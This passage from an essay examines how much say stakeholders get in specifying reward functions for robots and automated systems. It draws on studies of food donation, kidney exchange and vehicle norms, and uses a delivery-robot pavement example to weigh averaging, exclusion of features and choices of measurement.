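| Decision | Food donations | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|
| What might count | Stakeholders, in interviews | 100 online workers |
| Which candidates to keep | Researchers | Researchers |
| How to measure each one | Researchers | Researchers |
| How much each one counts | 23 participants | 289 online workers |
| How much each group's vote counts | Participants | Every worker counted equally |

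Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say a real exchange would need input from patients, donors, surgeons and others. They also note that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children. In both studies, researchers still controlled how a long list of concerns was reduced to a short list of measurements.

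### What robot studies let people choose

No robotics or driving study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have gone as far as the food-donation project. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) assigned people to imagine being either a pedestrian near a self-driving golf cart or a passenger in it. Participants considered nine situations and, for some of them, ticked every behaviour they would prefer from the cart. The pedestrian role at least brought bystanders' interests into the survey, but the researchers had written the list of behaviours, so participants could raise a new concern only when explaining their answers.

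In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), participants watched an automated car overtake a cyclist. In one version, the car considered the cyclist's safety and the rules of the road but not the passenger's wish to reach the office on time. At seven moments, participants rated how much the car seemed to consider each party. Such ratings could show that a car appears to ignore someone, but they don't give that person control over the reward.

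Some projects involve people more deeply but don't let them choose reward features. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), healthcare workers, engineers and artists designed hospital and care robots together, rather than acting as consultants. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), which reports on community discussions of robots for wellbeing, notes that such methods have not been fully developed for aligning robots with particular goals and values.

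In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill use one language model in place of a stakeholder or group of stakeholders, and another as a facilitator. The two models discuss what people might want, check what can be measured from the observation space, and write features as code. A person or another language model then chooses between imagined outcomes, and these choices set the features' weights. In tests that included highway driving, this method matched a reference reward more closely than asking a language model to write the whole reward.

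This takes much less effort than a year of meetings. But the researchers measured agreement with a reward they already had, so their tests can't show whether real pedestrians would have asked for something else. Concerns that the sensors can't measure also drop out during the conversation, before anyone has weighed them.

### Objections to asking people

Most people can't judge what is technically feasible, as engineers may point out, but the food-donation participants didn't need to. None of them had a background in programming, yet the fitted models predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons about 83% of the time on average. However, *WeBuildAI* used only eight features, and according to the paper, hundreds would require new techniques. Engineers can check feasibility after people have said what matters. They should then report what they dropped and why, since a feature may lack data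 only because nobody paid for a sensor.

A more serious worry is that consultation can make a fixed list look legitimate. In the food project, every participant said that the organisation's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer and more trustworthy. That trust is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the eight factors were the right ones, and the clients, who might have disagreed, did not take part. One volunteer, however, lost some trust in the charity after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

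*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule and notes that one group has a special role because it ultimately decides the rule's form. If a delivery company asks residents only how to weight speed against battery use, their votes cannot affect how close the robots come to them. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people can tire of taking part if repeated consultation brings no tangible results. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), the field has no shared principles for participation, so a company can use the word for anything from a brief survey to real control. A simple way to tell these apart is to ask whether participants can add a feature and what happens if they reject the whole list.

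People will also disagree, and the robot still needs one reward. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a simple solution for a heart-transplant system, which is to scale each person's weights to length 1 and take the average:

group weights = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) / m

Here m is the number of people and each w is one person's list of weights. The option that scores highest under the group weights also has the highest average score across the individuals. Suppose three customers care only about a delivery robot's speed, and one wheelchair user cares only about room on the pavement. The group weights are then 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for room. If the company asks 30 such customers and one wheelchair user, speed counts 30 times as much as room, so the result depends largely on whom the company asks.

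Averaging also misrepresents anyone whose main concern has no feature. Suppose a blind pedestrian's true weights are 0.98 on an audible warning and 0.14 each on speed and room. If the program has no feature for the warning, it scales the other two weights up to 0.71 each, so the average includes this person's two mild preferences as if they were strong and leaves out the strong one.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) criticises methods that learn a reward from many people's judgements, because they treat disagreement as noise around one correct answer and so settle trade-offs without showing how. The food project made its trade-offs more visible, because its staff could see how each group had ranked every suggestion. People don't need to agree if each can choose a setting, as passengers can in the car that offers a fast or a comfortable ride. But a robot on a pavement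 affects everyone there, so they have to share one setting.

Finally, perhaps nobody should be free to add certain features. Most people in the kidney survey thought race was an unacceptable basis for priority, and the researchers left it out. Lee and colleagues left out the type and address of each recipient organisation, which could suggest clients' race, gender or age and prompt biased answers. Removing a feature doesn't remove others that correlate with it, and the food model still used neighbourhood income and poverty, which are often linked to race in American cities.

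A public vote is a poor safeguard here, since the most popular attribute in the kidney survey was age, which many anti-discrimination laws protect. A blanket ban on using protected attributes would also be wrong, because a delivery robot may have to recognise a wheelchair to leave enough room for it. The rule should forbid using a feature to give someone lower priority but allow using it to accommodate them. Participants can inform this rule, but its protections shouldn't depend on a vote.

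### Conflicts that more data cannot settle

Dobbe and colleagues argue that many of these conflicts are political. They distinguish cases where a standard exists and a system could learn it from cases where people have not agreed on one. Reward learning assumes that a standard exists. If a town has never decided whether parcel deliveries or pedestrians take priority on its pavements, more demonstrations will not settle the question.

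Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a *hard choice* from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In such a choice, two options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. They extend the idea from Chang's case of one person choosing to groups with different interests and amounts of power, where settling the matter means that somebody gets their way.

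If designers leave a feature out, the system can't learn about it, even if people want to debate it. If they include it in the wrong form, they may rule out some objections. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want designers to create channels for dissent, meaning deliberate feedback unlike any the system has received before. This feedback has to reach someone who can change the list of features. If people still can't agree, Dobbe and colleagues want not building the system to remain an option.

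Dobbe and colleagues explain why a better survey won't always help, but they present a conceptual framework rather than a tested procedure, and they don't specify how much dissent should stop a project. Deciding not to build a system also leaves some people worse off. A town that bans delivery robots protects its pedestrians but disadvantages residents who can't easily leave home.

### What counts and how to measure it

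An appealing compromise is to let the public decide what must count and engineers decide how to measure it. Shi and Knox's process could be divided this way. Anyone can help with the first step, which is to list objectives and ask why each one matters until reaching the fundamental ones. "Avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time". It takes technical skill to then find something measurable for each fundamental objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

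This division does not work on a pavement. Suppose residents tell the company that its robots must leave people room. Before crossing at a corner, a robot has to wait either on the ramp where the pavement slopes down to the road or against a wall further back. The numbers are invented.

| Possible measure of leaving room | On the ramp | Against the wall | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest passer-by | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | Ramp |
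| People who must change course in an hour | 2 | 40 | Ramp |
| Free width on the ramp | 0.5 m | 1.2 m | Wall |

All three are reasonable ways to measure what the residents asked for. But half a metre is too narrow for most wheelchairs, so an engineer who measured distance, or counted people who changed course, would spare forty people a small detour and leave a wheelchair user unable to cross. The residents never decided that this trade-off was fair, and the engineer may not be aware of it.

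More detailed instructions help only up to a point. *Accessibility for Whom?* (Li, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of canes, walkers, mobility scooters, and manual and motorised wheelchairs about pavement barriers, and used their answers to design personalised maps. A map can show each person a different route, but a robot parks in one place for everyone. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) notes that concerns about access for disabled people have already led to calls for more participation in robot design.

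Measurement can also change the objective. Shi and Knox suggest that designers might redefine an objective if no set of measurements captures it. If a measurement isn't available during training, they suggest using one of its causes instead. These suggestions are practical, but an engineer who follows them may be deciding which outcomes matter. One of their examples measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk. A heavy robot that knocked away a blind person's cane would hardly slow down, so this measure would barely register the collision.

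The public therefore needs a say in the measurements too, which people can have without reading code. Engineers could show them situations in which the candidate measures conflict, such as the choice between the two waiting places, and ask which option is better. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) used a similar approach, comparing numerical measures with 70 people's ratings of 24 robot journeys for qualities such as friendliness and smoothness. Those participants watched two-dimensional animations from a laboratory, which would be a poor substitute for meeting the robot while using a wheelchair.

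Dividing decisions by who bears the consequences seems more defensible than dividing them into ends and means. A customer can choose whether the robot rings the bell or sends a message. The distance it keeps from strangers should depend on what those strangers say, including the ones who are hardest to recruit. Regulators should set the limits that no manufacturer may relax to make the robot faster, such as a requirement to keep ramps clear. Engineers would still do most of the work, but they should have to tell these groups which concerns the robot cannot measure, early enough for someone to demand another sensor or refuse the robot.
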